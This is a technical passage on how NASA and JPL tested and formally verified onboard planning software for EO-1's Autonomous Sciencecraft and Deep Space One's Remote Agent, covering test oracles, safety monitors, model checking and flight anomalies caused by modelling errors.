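A simple calculation shows how much a year without failure can prove. Suppose a version of ASE has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any simulated week. Its chance of passing the one-year threshold is

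0.95^52 ≈ 0.07,

so the threshold would probably stop it. But a version with a 1 per cent chance of failure per week would pass 59 per cent of the time. The one-week threshold on the flight testbeds is much weaker, since even the first version would pass it 95 per cent of the time. Chien notes that testing can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain, which is one reason for interest in model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible behaviours.

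### Recognising an unsafe command

A test is useful only if a program or person can decide whether the result is correct. Software engineers call that program or person a test oracle. Crashes are easy to detect, but a plan that overheats a camera can look normal.

The simulator used on the workstations and single-board computers checked ASE's activities against the timing, state and resource constraints in CASPER's own model. This can reveal that CASPER's search has ignored a constraint or that SCL has carried out a plan incorrectly, but not that a limit in the model is wrong, because the simulator applies the same limit.

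The team therefore built a separate safety monitor, whose developers worked without knowledge of the CASPER and SCL models. The monitor read the commands that ASE issued and passed them to a set of state machines, simple programs that each track a condition and update it as commands arrive. One for the instrument covers might switch to "open" when ASE commands them open, then report a violation if ASE commands a turn before closing them. The team treated every violation as a high-priority defect.

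The two checks detect different errors:

| Error | Check against CASPER's model | Safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| CASPER ignores a correct constraint in its model | Detects it | Detects it if the constraint concerns safety or operations |
| The model contains a wrong limit | Misses it | Detects it if a test exceeds the true limit |
| The model lacks a constraint that the reviewers listed | Misses it | Detects it if a test violates the constraint |
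| Modellers and reviewers both overlooked the constraint | Misses it | Misses it |

The monitor took its rules from the safety and model reviews, so the violations it could catch depended on how complete those reviews were. They also depended on the choice of test cases. The longest image in the tests took 60 seconds, so few cases would bring Hyperion near its 19-minute limit unless ASE left the camera on between images. The monitor read only commands, so it could not detect a cover that jammed after a correct command to close it.

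The flight testbeds used a more detailed simulator, Virtual Satellite, built independently of ASE. It represented each subsystem, including states and resources that the CASPER and SCL models left out, so it could reveal side effects that the modellers had not considered. But the testbeds were slow, so few tests could run on them, and the simulators contained some wrong assumptions that were found only in flight.

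Another program checked whether CASPER had achieved the goals in each scenario. This was necessary because a planner that never takes an image will usually pass every safety check.

### Choosing tests for the Remote Agent's planner

ASE varied a baseline scenario in a way that resembled earlier tests of the Remote Agent's planner on Deep Space One. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) identifies two ways the planner could fail: it could produce an incorrect plan or find no plan within the time limit.

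They described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera switch and the duration of a turn. One set of 119 cases changed a single parameter at a time. Another set of 126 cases covered all pairs of the chosen values, and 22 more cases tested the planner's connections to other software. The tests and the rest of development found these defects:

| Type of defect | Found by changing one parameter | Added by testing pairs | Found in other ways |
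|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Connections to other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Simple variations found 37 of the 51 defects that led to incorrect plans, and pairs added only five. Pairs were more useful for finding cases in which the planner ran out of time, probably because these cases often involve several constraints at once. The table includes only defects that somebody eventually found, so the true proportions may differ.

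One defect that pairwise testing missed depended on three values: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation images, and the duration of the turn to the first asteroid. Three parameters with three values each have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, but nine cases are enough to include every pair of values. The other 18 combinations may never run, and one of them may trigger the defect.

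The testers also chose some values badly. Nayak and colleagues report that the tests assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, while real turns could take over an hour. Shortly before the flight, the project replaced the main six-day scenario with a two-day one. This removed spare time between activities, and the planner sometimes got stuck and failed to finish in time.

It was too late to rebuild the whole test set, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to make a new plan. The engineers used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 times at which the plan's structure would change. They ran 88 cases at, near and between these times and found two more defects. They also estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times, and prepared procedures for that event. This method uses the model to find difficult cases, whereas the pairs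 method treats all parameters alike.

Computing time was not the main limit on the number of tests. Smith and colleagues report that one round of testing took 5.6 work-weeks:

| Task | Work-weeks |
|---|---|
| Updating and debugging test cases and tools | 3.0 |
| Running the tests | 0.1 |
| Reviewing the results | 1.5 |
| Reporting defects and confirming repairs | 1.0 |

Most of the updating was needed because the model, the goals and the file formats kept changing, so a faster computer would have saved the staff little time.

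The spacecraft's best testbeds also limited testing. The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them, so it tried most variations on simpler computers and kept the best testbeds for the expected scenarios and a few safety tests. For the expected scenarios, subsystem engineers also read the record of commands, and a program checked it against flight rules.

A known defect was not always worth repairing, because any change to the code could introduce a new defect and required more testing. From January 1999, a board of senior team members reviewed each proposed repair to the Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The team often preferred to restrict the flight scenario so that the defect would not matter.

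### Checking the Remote Agent's plans

People could not carefully read every plan from these tests. Feather and Smith's *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes a program that did much of the checking. It loaded each plan's activities into a database and automatically translated the planner's more than 200 constraints into database queries. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes.

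For example, one constraint requires every idle period of the ion engine to lie directly between two periods of thrust:

end of earlier thrust = start of idle period, and end of idle period = start of later thrust.

If an idle period ends at 14:00 but the next thrust starts at 14:05, the program reports a violation. Checking a plan is much easier than producing one, because the program only has to examine a single finished plan.

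A plan can also satisfy a constraint without testing it. If a plan contains no idle periods, it cannot violate the rule above. Feather and Smith made the program report such cases separately so that testers could see which constraints each plan had tested. If a constraint required an activity that might fall after the end of the plan, the program listed it as a check for the next plan.

These automatic checks could show when the planning engine failed to enforce its model, but they had the same weakness as ASE's basic simulator. As Smith and colleagues put it, "there is little point in validating the model against itself". They wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in formal logic and had spacecraft experts review the English versions. Chien also mentions checks that the team derived from flight rules.

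The additional checks were particularly useful when the planner's language could not express a rule directly. The modellers then had to split the rule into several constraints, which together might not have the intended effect. The database language was more flexible, so Smith could often write the original rule as one query and check the plans against it. This could reveal a mistake in the split, but not an error in the original rule or a rule the experts had forgotten.

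ASE's safety monitor read the final commands instead of the plan, so it could also detect errors that SCL introduced when it expanded an activity.

The Remote Agent's planner showed no faults in flight. It produced a correct plan even though its list of asteroids differed slightly from the one in the ground tests. This is encouraging, but two short flight scenarios could test only a small part of the planner's possible behavior.

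### Flight tests in stages

The team's gradual handover of control to ASE began with image analysis:

| Date | Test | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Cloud detection | Image analysis onboard |
| May 2003 | Command path | A working connection from ASE to the flight software |
| July 2003 | Commands from CASPER on the ground | Real effects of CASPER's sequences |
| August 2003 | Upload of the full software | All parts of ASE on the satellite |
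| October 2003 | Dark calibration image and downlink | Commands from ASE in orbit |
| January 2004 | Science observation | Turning to a target and back |
| March–April 2004 | Second image in response to the first | A choice of target based on onboard analysis |

This order made problems easier to locate. For example, if one of CASPER's sequences failed in July, the onboard planner could not be the cause, because CASPER was still running on the ground.

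For the validation flights in 2004, the ASE and EO-1 teams wrote a scenario about a week ahead and ran it several times on the flight testbed. They checked that CASPER's plan had no conflicts, that its choice of goals made sense, and that SCL issued the commands on time and in a safe order. They also recorded how many repairs CASPER made, how long each repair took and when each subsystem received its commands. After the flight, they compared these records with the satellite's logs and telemetry, investigated every difference and updated ASE where necessary.

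The team also limited the harm a wrong decision could do. In the cloud-detection tests, ASE was supposed to delete cloudy images, but the engineers replaced the deletion with a dummy activity. The satellite sent down the image along with ASE's decision, so the engineers could check the decision without losing any data.

JPL's formal validation required five successes in each of four tasks:

| Task | Requirement | Dates of success in 2004 |
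|---|---|---|
| Downlink | Within one week of the request | 8, 14, 22 (twice) and 29 January |
| Image of a chosen target | Within two weeks of the request | 8, 14, 22 (twice) and 29 January |
| Selection of data to keep | Based on onboard analysis | 25 March, 29 April, 7, 12 and 14 May |
| Choice of a new target | Based on onboard analysis, once within 48 hours | 17 and 25 March, 29 April, 7 and 12 May |

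The 20 successes seem to come from only about 11 separate runs, because one run could count towards two tasks. Five successes are also a small sample, since a task that fails one time in five still has a 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33 chance of succeeding five times in a row. The validation showed that ASE could do each task in orbit, but not how often it would fail. Routine use provided a much larger sample. By 8 August 2005, ASE had taken over 2,700 more images, completed over 1,000 more downlinks and chosen new targets another 300 times.

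## Formal verification of planning models

Tests and flights cover only a sample of the plans that a model permits. Formal verification uses mathematical analysis to prove something about all of them, for example that no permitted plan turns the satellite while its instrument covers are open. The usual tool is a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach for forbidden ones. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, the series of steps that led there. If it completes the search without finding any, it has proved that the model excludes the forbidden states.

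A proof that every plan the model permits is safe also covers any strange plan that CASPER's heuristics might produce and no tester has seen. Engineers still have to trust that CASPER produces only plans the model permits and that the model matches the satellite.

### A toy model of a cover and a turn

Suppose a model has two state variables. The instrument cover is either closed or open, and the satellite is either still or turning (engineers call such a turn a slew). The forbidden state is an open cover during a turn. An engineer writes four rules:

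| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cover | Cover is closed | Cover is open |
| Close the cover | Cover is open | Cover is closed |
| Start a turn | Satellite is still and cover is closed | Satellite is turning |
| End a turn | Satellite is turning | Satellite is still |

The model looks safe because a turn can start only with the cover closed. The model checker begins with a closed cover and a still satellite, tries every possible action, and then does the same from each new state:

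| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, still | Open the cover | Open, still |
| Closed, still | Start a turn | Closed, turning |
| Open, still | Close the cover | Closed, still (already explored) |
| Closed, turning | End the turn | Closed, still (already explored) |
| Closed, turning | Open the cover | Open, turning (forbidden) |

In the two-step counterexample, the satellite starts a turn and then opens the cover. The engineer forgot that the cover must stay closed until the turn ends. Once the engineer adds "satellite is still" to the conditions for opening the cover, the checker finds only three reachable states, and no action leads from any of them to the forbidden state.

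This result applies to plans of any length, because even a plan with a thousand turns only moves among the same three states. Ordinary tests might never have exposed the error, because both versions of the model permit a normal observation, in which the satellite turns, stops, opens the cover, takes the image, closes the cover and turns back. However, the proof does not apply to a cover that jams, because every command in this model succeeds.

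### The Remote Agent's planner models

A real model has far more states. With k state variables that each have n possible values, there can be up to n^k combinations. The 1998 model of EO-1 had 10 state variables and 14 resources. If each variable had four values and each resource had ten levels (both numbers are invented), there would be

4^10 × 10^14 ≈ 10^20 combinations,

although the constraints would make many of them unreachable.

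Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes an early experiment that he, Penix and Havelund reported in 1998. They translated a small robot model, written in the language of Deep Space One's planner, by hand for the model checkers SMV, Spin and Murphi, leaving out all timing. The analysis revealed several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi took about 30 seconds each.

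Spin and Murphi list states one at a time. SMV, a symbolic model checker, uses a logical formula to represent a whole set of states. In the corrected toy model, the formula "the cover is closed or the satellite is still" describes all three reachable states. If the satellite also had 20 heaters that could each be on or off, there would be 3 × 2^20 states, or about 3.1 million, but the same formula would describe them all. Symbolic model checking therefore suits planning models, which usually permit many actions at any moment. In the worst case, though, the formulas become too large.

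Planning also depends on time, which these checkers could not represent. Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund therefore translated planner models for UPPAAL, a checker with clocks, in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*. In their example, a rover with four possible states collects a rock with two possible states. If picking up the rock takes 3 to 9 time units, the translation resets a clock when the pick-up starts, allows the pick-up to end only once the clock reaches 3, and forces it to end by 9.

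Khatib and colleagues used UPPAAL to check whether the rover could ever have the rock. It could, and the steps UPPAAL returned were a plan for collecting it. A model checker can thus also test a planner: if the checker finds a plan and the planner does not, the planner's search has missed it. They demonstrated the method but reported no defects in the flight model. Their translation worked for models of limited size and complexity, and they considered complete planning models much too complex to translate.

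### Livingstone's diagnosis models

Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis system, was easier to check. Its models describe each component by its normal and faulty modes. A valve, for example, can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. Quantities such as the flow through the valve have only a few rough values, such as "off", "low", "nominal" and "high", so the translation does not need real numbers.

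In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons present a program that translates these models for SMV. Engineers write the properties they want to check in Livingstone's notation, and the program converts any counterexample back into that notation. It also has ready-made checks for common errors, including conflicting mode changes. For example, a model might require a closed valve to open whenever it receives an "open" command, and to stay closed whenever the pressure is high. If the command arrives at high pressure, the model requires two different modes at once.

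Pecheur and Simmons applied the translator to Deep Space One's several-thousand-line Livingstone model. They found several bugs, which they call minor, even though other engineers had already tested the model extensively. This is better evidence than the robot example because the model was full-sized and had been through an ordinary test programme.

Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the same translator for a plant that would make rocket propellant from the atmosphere of Mars. Their model had about 10^50 states, and SMV could check it in less than a minute. Pecheur (2001) gives a count of 7.16 × 10^55, possibly for a different version of the model. The plant's components mostly react to commands rather than follow long sequences, so every state was at most three steps from the start.

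Even with a correct model, Livingstone might give a wrong diagnosis because it lacks the sensor readings to distinguish two faults or because its search misses the right explanation. Pecheur therefore proposed running the real diagnosis program against a simulator while a test program systematically explores the possible events, as a model checker would. *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, by Lindsey and Pecheur, presents a tool for such tests. These tests cover fewer situations than a check of the model alone because the real program runs more slowly.

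A later version, Livingstone 2, flew on EO-1 as an additional experiment. According to Chien, the mission did not use it operationally.

### EO-1's own planning model

JPL later applied model checking to the planning model that operated EO-1. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005) had presented a method for checking such models with Spin. *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (Havelund, Groce and colleagues) describes a program called Map that automatically translates the models for Spin.

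Map turns each activity into a small process with two steps, its beginning and its end. Each step waits until its conditions hold and then updates the states and resources. Spin tries every order in which the steps can happen. Five activities with no constraints between them can begin and end in

10! ÷ 2^5 = 113,400 different orders,

which is already too many for a person to read.

Havelund and colleagues demonstrated the method on a rover that drills, transmits its results and charges its battery. They used Spin to check the claim that no plan leads to a transmission, so that any counterexample would be a plan that does. Spin returned one in which the rover transmitted before it had drilled, because the model lacked a constraint requiring the data buffer to be full before a transmission.

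After they added this constraint, Spin found no plan. The battery started at 75 units and charging added 25, but drilling used 70 and transmitting used 30. This left nothing, and the model required at least 10 units at all times. They raised the starting charge to 85 and the battery's capacity from 100 to 110, and Spin then found the expected plan. They also confirmed that no plan transmits without drilling first.

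On a real rover, engineers could not fix the power problem by entering a higher battery charge in the model. The checker can show that the numbers are incompatible, but someone has to find out which number is wrong, or whether the rover cannot do the work.

EO-1's model had well over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines, roughly ten times as many as the 1998 version. Its designers were concerned that one activity might read from the solid state recorder while another was writing to it. Spin searched for such a clash in two experiments:

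| States explored | Time on one processor | Time on eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

Spin found no unsafe plans. This is much stronger evidence than the roughly 100 plans that Havelund and colleagues give as typical for inspection by hand, but it is not a proof, and it concerns only one property. To save memory, Spin stored only a few bits for each state, so it could treat a new state as already explored and skip it. Havelund and colleagues claim a high probability that unsafe plans are absent, but they do not estimate what share of the states Spin covered.

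Map does not translate durations or real numbers, and engineers have to rewrite any C++ functions in the model by hand. This affects which of EO-1's constraints the method could check:

| Constraint | What the checker must represent | Can Map's translation represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Covers stay closed during a turn | States and their order | Yes |
| No new image between a downlink and the clearing of the recorder | Order of activities | Yes |
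| At most 63 files on the recorder | Whole numbers | Yes |
| Hyperion on for at most 19 minutes | Time | No |
| Hyperion's imaging modules below their maximum temperature | Time and continuous change | No |

Of the two published hazards, the method is therefore much better suited to instruments exposed to the sun than to instruments left on too long. It could also have found the plan in which ASE deletes an image before sending it down. An engineer could approximate the 19-minute limit by counting whole minutes, but a counter from 0 to 20 can multiply the number of states by 21, and each further timer multiplies it again.

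### Checking one plan at a time

A plan validator checks a single finished plan against a model, much as the test oracles for the Remote Agent did. It does not have to explore every possible plan, so it can handle time and changing quantities more easily. The best-known validator is VAL, which checks plans written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a common notation in planning research. VAL accepts activities that change a quantity continuously, such as filling a car's tank at a constant rate, according to its web page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*. ASPEN's models use a different language, so engineers would have to translate them before using VAL.

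A validator can catch a planner that breaks its own rules, but approving one plan is no evidence that the next is valid. An onboard planner keeps producing new plans, so the validator would have to run onboard too. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar tool, a "telecommand verifier" that uses a formal model of the satellite's behavior to check onboard whether a sequence of instructions is safe to execute. It resembles ASE's safety monitor, but the monitor examined test results on the ground, whereas the verifier would check commands in orbit before they run.

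Plans with flexible times are harder to validate because one plan can unfold in many ways. Suppose a turn takes between five and eight minutes, the cover then takes one minute to open, and the image must start at exactly 10:00. If the turn starts at 9:51, the cover is open by 10:00 at the latest. If it starts at 9:53, the plan works when the turn takes five minutes but fails when it takes eight, so a validator that tries only one duration can miss the failure.

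Cesta, Finzi and colleagues check such plans with timed game automata, which model execution as a game in which the executive chooses when to start activities and the environment determines how long the uncertain ones take. The checker looks for a strategy that succeeds whatever the environment does. They report that the method is feasible and fast enough to analyse a plan before execution. In *Using Validation and Verification Techniques for Robust Plan Execution*, Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta use the same technique to generate a controller that carries out a flexible plan, and test it on a real-world case.

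### Chien's four obstacles

Few teams have used these methods on planners that flew. In his survey of spacecraft autonomy, Chien finds that most teams limited formal methods to static code analysers, which check code for common faults without running it. The ASE team ran several on all its code. Chien still considers formal methods essential for future missions but names four obstacles: specification, representation, tractability and expertise.

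To prove something about a planner, engineers need formal descriptions of its model, its planning algorithm and the conditions its plans must meet. Chien points out that describing the algorithm and the conditions takes a great deal of effort, and the descriptions may be wrong. A declarative model helps because it is already formal and a program can translate it. Pecheur argues that engineers can trust the planning engine as a C programmer trusts a compiler, while specialists verify the engine once for all its users. This is reasonable for a mature engine, but it carries some risk because even highly verified software can contain defects. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the Space Shuttle's avionics software. At that rate, ASE's code, at over 100,000 lines, would contain about ten.

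The conditions to check are harder to supply automatically. A hazard review provides a good starting list, but an engineer has to state each hazard precisely, and the checker cannot check for hazards that nobody listed.

Spacecraft are difficult to represent because their models combine geometry, continuous quantities and several time scales. Chien notes that practical problems are usually finite, so they do not need the most general logics. Engineers can also replace a quantity that is difficult to model with a stricter rule. For example, EO-1 bans turning with open covers, which avoids the need to calculate the angle to the sun. This approach works less well for temperature, where a rule strict enough to be safe might prevent the spacecraft from taking many useful images.

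Even a model that a checker can represent may have too many states to search. Chien suggests looking for violations instead of a complete proof, and spreading the search over many computers. Map also leaves out parts of the model that cannot affect the property being checked. But at the speed of JPL's eight processors, searching 10^20 states would take over 35 million years. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, however, since SMV handled the propellant plant's 10^50 states in under a minute. The model's structure matters more, and EO-1's long sequences of activities may suit symbolic checking less well. Research on tractability continues with Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025), mostly at the German Aerospace Center, who analyse how well model checking scales for spacecraft design.

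The work also requires rare skills. Chien describes the people who applied Spin to the Curiosity rover's software as world-class experts. When specialists checked the Remote Agent's executive, they spent about one and a half work-months building a model by hand and less than a week checking it. Automatic translation removes much of the manual modeling, and the engineers at Kennedy never had to write in SMV's language. Pecheur expects developers to use model checking once it is "just another button" in their usual tools.

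*Verification for space robotics*, by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, summarises a survey of research on autonomous robots from 2007 to 2018. Model checking was by far the most common approach, with 32 cases against three for theorem proving, in which a program helps an expert construct a logical proof. By the late 2010s, robot developers had rarely adopted formal methods, because they saw them as difficult and as an extra step, and often lacked suitable tools.

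### Planning models drafted by language models

Language models can draft a planning model from an English description. This could speed up the translation of operations documents into constraints, which engineers did by hand for Deep Space One and EO-1. A planner or validator can then automatically find some faults in the draft, such as an activity that requires an undefined state, and the language model can try to repair them.

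Such checks are poor at catching wrong limits and missing constraints, because a validator compares each plan with the same draft model that contains the error. A missing constraint also makes goals easier to reach, so it causes no planning difficulties that would reveal it.

Automatic repair could also make a model less safe. If no plan reaches a goal, deleting a correct constraint may be the easiest way to produce one, just as the drilling rover could complete its work once its model contained a fuller battery. Engineers therefore need safety conditions from a separate source, such as a hazard review. If the same language model drafts both the constraints and the safety conditions, it may make the same mistake in both, in which case the model checker will find no violation.

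## Flight anomalies and what they showed about the model

The EO-1 team reviewed and tested its models on the ground, but some errors still reached orbit. Published accounts of the resulting anomalies show which kinds of error review and testing missed and how well the other safeguards worked.

### The anomalies up to July 2005

JPL counted about 25 anomalies in the 22 months from September 2003 to July 2005. Four of them caused the loss of planned images, which the team called scenes. By 8 August ASE had taken over 2,700 images since its validation, or roughly 108 for every anomaly. This ratio is only a guide, because the anomaly count starts before the validation and includes problems with downlinks and ground procedures. Many of the anomalies were minor, but one in February 2005 caused the loss of 11 scenes.

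JPL divides the anomalies into four classes and describes 14 of them in detail:

| Class | Cause | Detailed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The CASPER or SCL model does not match the satellite | 5 |
| Software | An ordinary programming fault | 6 |
| Operator | Commands or files from the ground that ASE does not expect | 3 |
| Hardware | A failure of the satellite's equipment | 0 |

JPL and Tran et al. both say that modelling errors were the most common class of anomaly, but among the anomalies described in detail, software faults outnumber modelling errors six to five. Modelling errors may still be the most common class across all 25 anomalies, because about ten have no published description.

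The classes also overlap. JPL fixed two of its five modelling errors by patching CASPER's scheduling algorithm, so part of the problem was in the engine. JPL attributed another lost image to the operators, although an extra constraint in the model could have prevented the loss. The absence of hardware cases is also weak evidence, because the team chose not to focus on detecting them.

Anomalies were more frequent after new software releases. Chien and colleagues report that the team uploaded only four versions in about 18 months, partly because each upload took three weeks. The team tested early versions broadly in simulation. Broad testing of later versions took months and found little, so the engineers tested mainly what they had changed.

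One of these later releases included a program that summarised image data and wrote its results into memory that CASPER was using. CASPER crashed while the satellite was idle, and the recorder's processor restarted. JPL had tested the program, but its testbed had no real recorder and therefore no valid image data. The engineers could not reproduce the crash on the ground and found the cause only by going through the release's new features.

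### 1 April 2004: image processing stopped by a false failure

Tran and colleagues trace four anomalies through the layers of ASE. In the earliest, ASE had to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and decide from the image whether to take more. After taking the image, it had to copy the data it needed from the recorder into working memory, a step called band-stripping. One program would immediately identify snow, water, ice and land, and another would look for clouds an hour later. In the model, neither program could run unless band-stripping had succeeded.

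Band-stripping succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's time code made SCL's completion check time out. SCL treated the step as failed and did not update its database. CASPER, which monitored the database, found that a requirement for both image-analysis programs was now unmet.

CASPER could no longer stop the program that identified snow and ice. The program was due straight after band-stripping, so CASPER had already locked it in the plan and sent it to SCL. SCL checked the requirement itself, found that it was not met and withheld the command. CASPER could remove the cloud check from the plan because it was still an hour away.

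ASE therefore analysed nothing, and the operators noticed SCL's warnings at the next contact. Both responses would have been correct if band-stripping had really failed. The constraint was right but was applied to incorrect information about the satellite. Tran and colleagues suggest that SCL could check several database records before treating a step as failed.

### July 2004: a voltage rule that blocked a downlink

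On 14 July by JPL's account, or 15 July by Tran and colleagues', ASE was due to send its stored images to the ground over the X-band radio and then clear the recorder. The SCL model required the radio transceiver's voltage and current to be at the correct levels before SCL could switch it on. But these readings are valid only when the transceiver is already on:

- Switching on requires valid readings at the correct levels.
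- Valid readings require the transceiver to be on.

If the transceiver is off, SCL can never switch it on without breaking the rule.

SCL blocked the downlink. Another constraint required a successful downlink before the recorder could be cleared, so SCL blocked that step too, and the images were preserved. The operators saw the warnings during the contact, started the downlink by hand and received the data.

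A reviewer could easily approve this rule, since it sounds sensible to check the voltage before switching on a radio. Tests did not reveal the problem either, because the EO-1 testbed had no transceiver and its simulator always reported the levels of a transceiver that was switched on. Neither account explains why the rule had not blocked ASE's successful downlinks in January. The team fixed the problem by deleting the rule.

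### 31 January 2005: a contact deleted after operators intervened

Several hours before a scheduled contact, mission staff made an unscheduled one without going through CASPER. They switched the transceiver on by hand and switched it off when they finished.

CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off. When SCL reported that the transceiver was on, CASPER projected that it would stay on until the scheduled contact. The contact began by switching the transceiver on. Because the model did not allow switching on a transceiver that was already on, CASPER treated this step as a conflict and deleted the contact.

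The conflict disappeared as soon as the operators switched the transceiver off, and later contacts went ahead. CASPER did not restore the deleted contact because adding an activity too close to its start time was risky.

CASPER could have avoided the loss by waiting, since the conflict was hours away. JPL had started work on repair heuristics that account for how soon a conflict will occur, but these were still experimental. The team instead deleted the constraints on how the transceiver's state could change. It considered this "not ideal" but judged that it posed no risk to the satellite.

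Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*, describe a similar problem with power. ASE sends some commands slightly early to allow for delays, so a device may start before its planned time. Suppose the satellite has 600 watts, other activities use 450, and a device that uses 100 is due to start at 10:00. If it starts ten seconds early, CASPER adds the measured power to the power it still expects from 10:00:

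450 + 100 + 100 = 650 watts.

The true total is 550, but CASPER predicts a shortage and may delete later activities to resolve it. By 10:00 it has removed the duplicate from its prediction, but it may already have deleted an image. The developers wanted software that could recognise an early start and suppress the unnecessary response. They also wanted to suppress large plan changes when operators command the satellite directly.

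### 26 February 2005: a cover command sent twice

After ASE photographed an area in Peru, SCL sent the command to close the cover of the Advanced Land Imager. The cover closed, but a sudden rise in processor use kept SCL from processing the new reading. SCL's check failed, so it sent the command again.

This false alarm had almost no consequences, because telling a closed cover to close does no harm. If the cover had stayed open, the repeated command might have protected the camera. Other commands may be less safe to repeat. For example, a second command to start recording might create an extra file.

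To avoid such false alarms, Tran and colleagues again propose checking more than one measurement. For Hyperion's covers, one measurement shows whether a cover is open or closed, and another shows how far it has opened. A second measurement would help if one sensor were faulty, but it might not have helped here, because SCL had too little processor time to process the new reading and could have processed both readings late.

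### Wrong times in the models

Some modelling errors made ASE act at the wrong time. For example, the models left out the delay of several seconds before the cameras received a command. The team also had to correct the run times that the models gave for the image-analysis programs. These were guesses until the team could measure them in flight, because the engineers had run the programs on Linux computers several orders of magnitude faster than the flight testbeds, and the testbeds had only simulated image data.

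Another timing error appeared on 11 August 2004, when ASE calibrated a camera. The recorder should stop only after the cameras do, but ASE sent the stop command a couple of seconds too early. SCL had a constraint against this, but allowed the command because the commands were so close together that its database did not have the cameras' current state. The team fixed the CASPER model to schedule the stop command later.

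SCL's constraint was correct but failed because it relied on old data. When two commands are only seconds apart, the planner has to leave enough time between them for the executive to check the satellite's state.

### Errors of excess and errors of omission

The July 2004 and January 2005 cases involved errors of excess, in which a model forbids something that is safe. In an error of omission, the model lacks a constraint it needs or has one that is too loose.

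In all four of Tran and colleagues' cases, ASE was too cautious. It withheld or removed an activity that could have gone ahead, or repeated a command unnecessarily. As a result, the team lost an analysis and a contact, and could have lost a downlink, but none of these responses endangered the satellite.

An error of excess is usually easy to find if it blocks something the operators requested. In July 2004, they noticed the missing downlink during the contact. A rule that only makes operations less efficient can last much longer. Until 2009, EO-1 returned to its neutral position after every one or two images, and its operators were used to this.

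An omission may have no effect for years. It becomes visible only when a plan violates the missing constraint and someone notices the result. Suppose an omission leads to a dangerous plan once in every 10,000 images. The chance that it does not do so in 2,700 images is

0.9999^2,700 ≈ 0.76.

A team could therefore easily find several errors of excess in this period and still miss a more serious omission. The four cases are also a poor sample for estimating how common each kind of error is, because Tran and colleagues chose them for a paper about how ASE kept the satellite safe.

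JPL's longer list contains cases in which ASE did too much rather than too little:

| Date | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2003 | A limit on how long ASE could occupy the processor | The recorder switched off during an image |
| 11 August 2004 | Enough time between stopping the cameras and stopping the recorder | The recorder stopped too early |
| 6 December 2004 | A rule against giving two images the same file number | The recorder could not store the second image |

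JPL classes only the August case as a modelling error. It was also the least noticeable of the three, since engineers found it by analysing the command sequence afterwards. A team that investigates only failed activities would probably miss such an error.

The November case took two and a half weeks to explain. Near the end of an image, ASE and the flight software used all of the processor's capacity, compared with 80 per cent in ground tests. This delayed a routine task that checks the recorder's memory. The task only had to go through the memory a certain number of times a day, but if it did not run for eight seconds, the processor reset and fault protection switched the recorder off. This was the response missing from the documentation, so a modeller could not have learned about the eight-second limit there. The team changed the flight software so that a delay in this task no longer switched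 the recorder off.

In the December case, ground staff assigned the file numbers by hand and gave two consecutive images the same one. CASPER accepted both because its model had no rule about file numbers. Such a rule needed an extra ASPEN module, which JPL had left off the satellite to save memory and reduce risk. The team instead added the check to the ground script that prepared CASPER's goals, so someone who reviewed only the model would not see the constraint.

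### Two overlapping images and an open cover

The planner's most serious published anomalies occurred on 21 February and 19 June 2005. Both started when CASPER tried to resolve a conflict between two overlapping images.

In February, the repair left the satellite in an abnormal state that CASPER could not correct. Every later image conflicted with that state, so CASPER kept deleting images, and 11 were lost. Operators realised something was wrong when no images came down during contacts, and stopped ASE. The deletions were also excessively cautious, but losing 11 images was much worse than losing a single contact.

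In June, ASE opened the instrument covers, but the activity that should have closed them never went ahead. CASPER again began deleting images that conflicted with the open covers. Each image came with a command to turn the satellite back towards the Earth, which CASPER did not delete.

Before the flights, the experts had listed turning with open covers as a hazard. SCL's script required closed covers for the turn, so when it found them open, it closed them and then turned the satellite, which returned it to a normal state. The published safeguard for SCL only blocked such a turn. If SCL had done only that, the satellite might have stayed pointed away from the Earth with its cameras exposed. Withholding a command is therefore not always safe, and a good executive sometimes has to correct the state first.

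The June case also shows a limit to what a conflict-free plan can guarantee. CASPER sends activities to SCL as they come due and continues to change the rest of the plan. Even if a plan correctly includes both opening and closing a cover, a later repair can drop the closing after ASE has carried out the opening.

JPL patched the scheduling algorithm after both anomalies. The earlier patch either did not cover the June case or was not yet on the satellite. The engineers also considered a separate program that would detect when the satellite had been in an abnormal state for a long time and have CASPER restore it. They did not build it because it would have changed too much of the system.

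### Reviewing the deletion of a constraint

The team resolved two of the four cases by deleting constraints. Deletion can create an error of omission, but it is tempting because it immediately removes the obstacle. It is also quick, since engineers only have to upload a new model file and restart ASE, whereas a change to the program requires a patch.

Every plan that satisfied the old model also satisfies the new one, and the new model may permit others:

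plans permitted before ⊆ plans permitted after.

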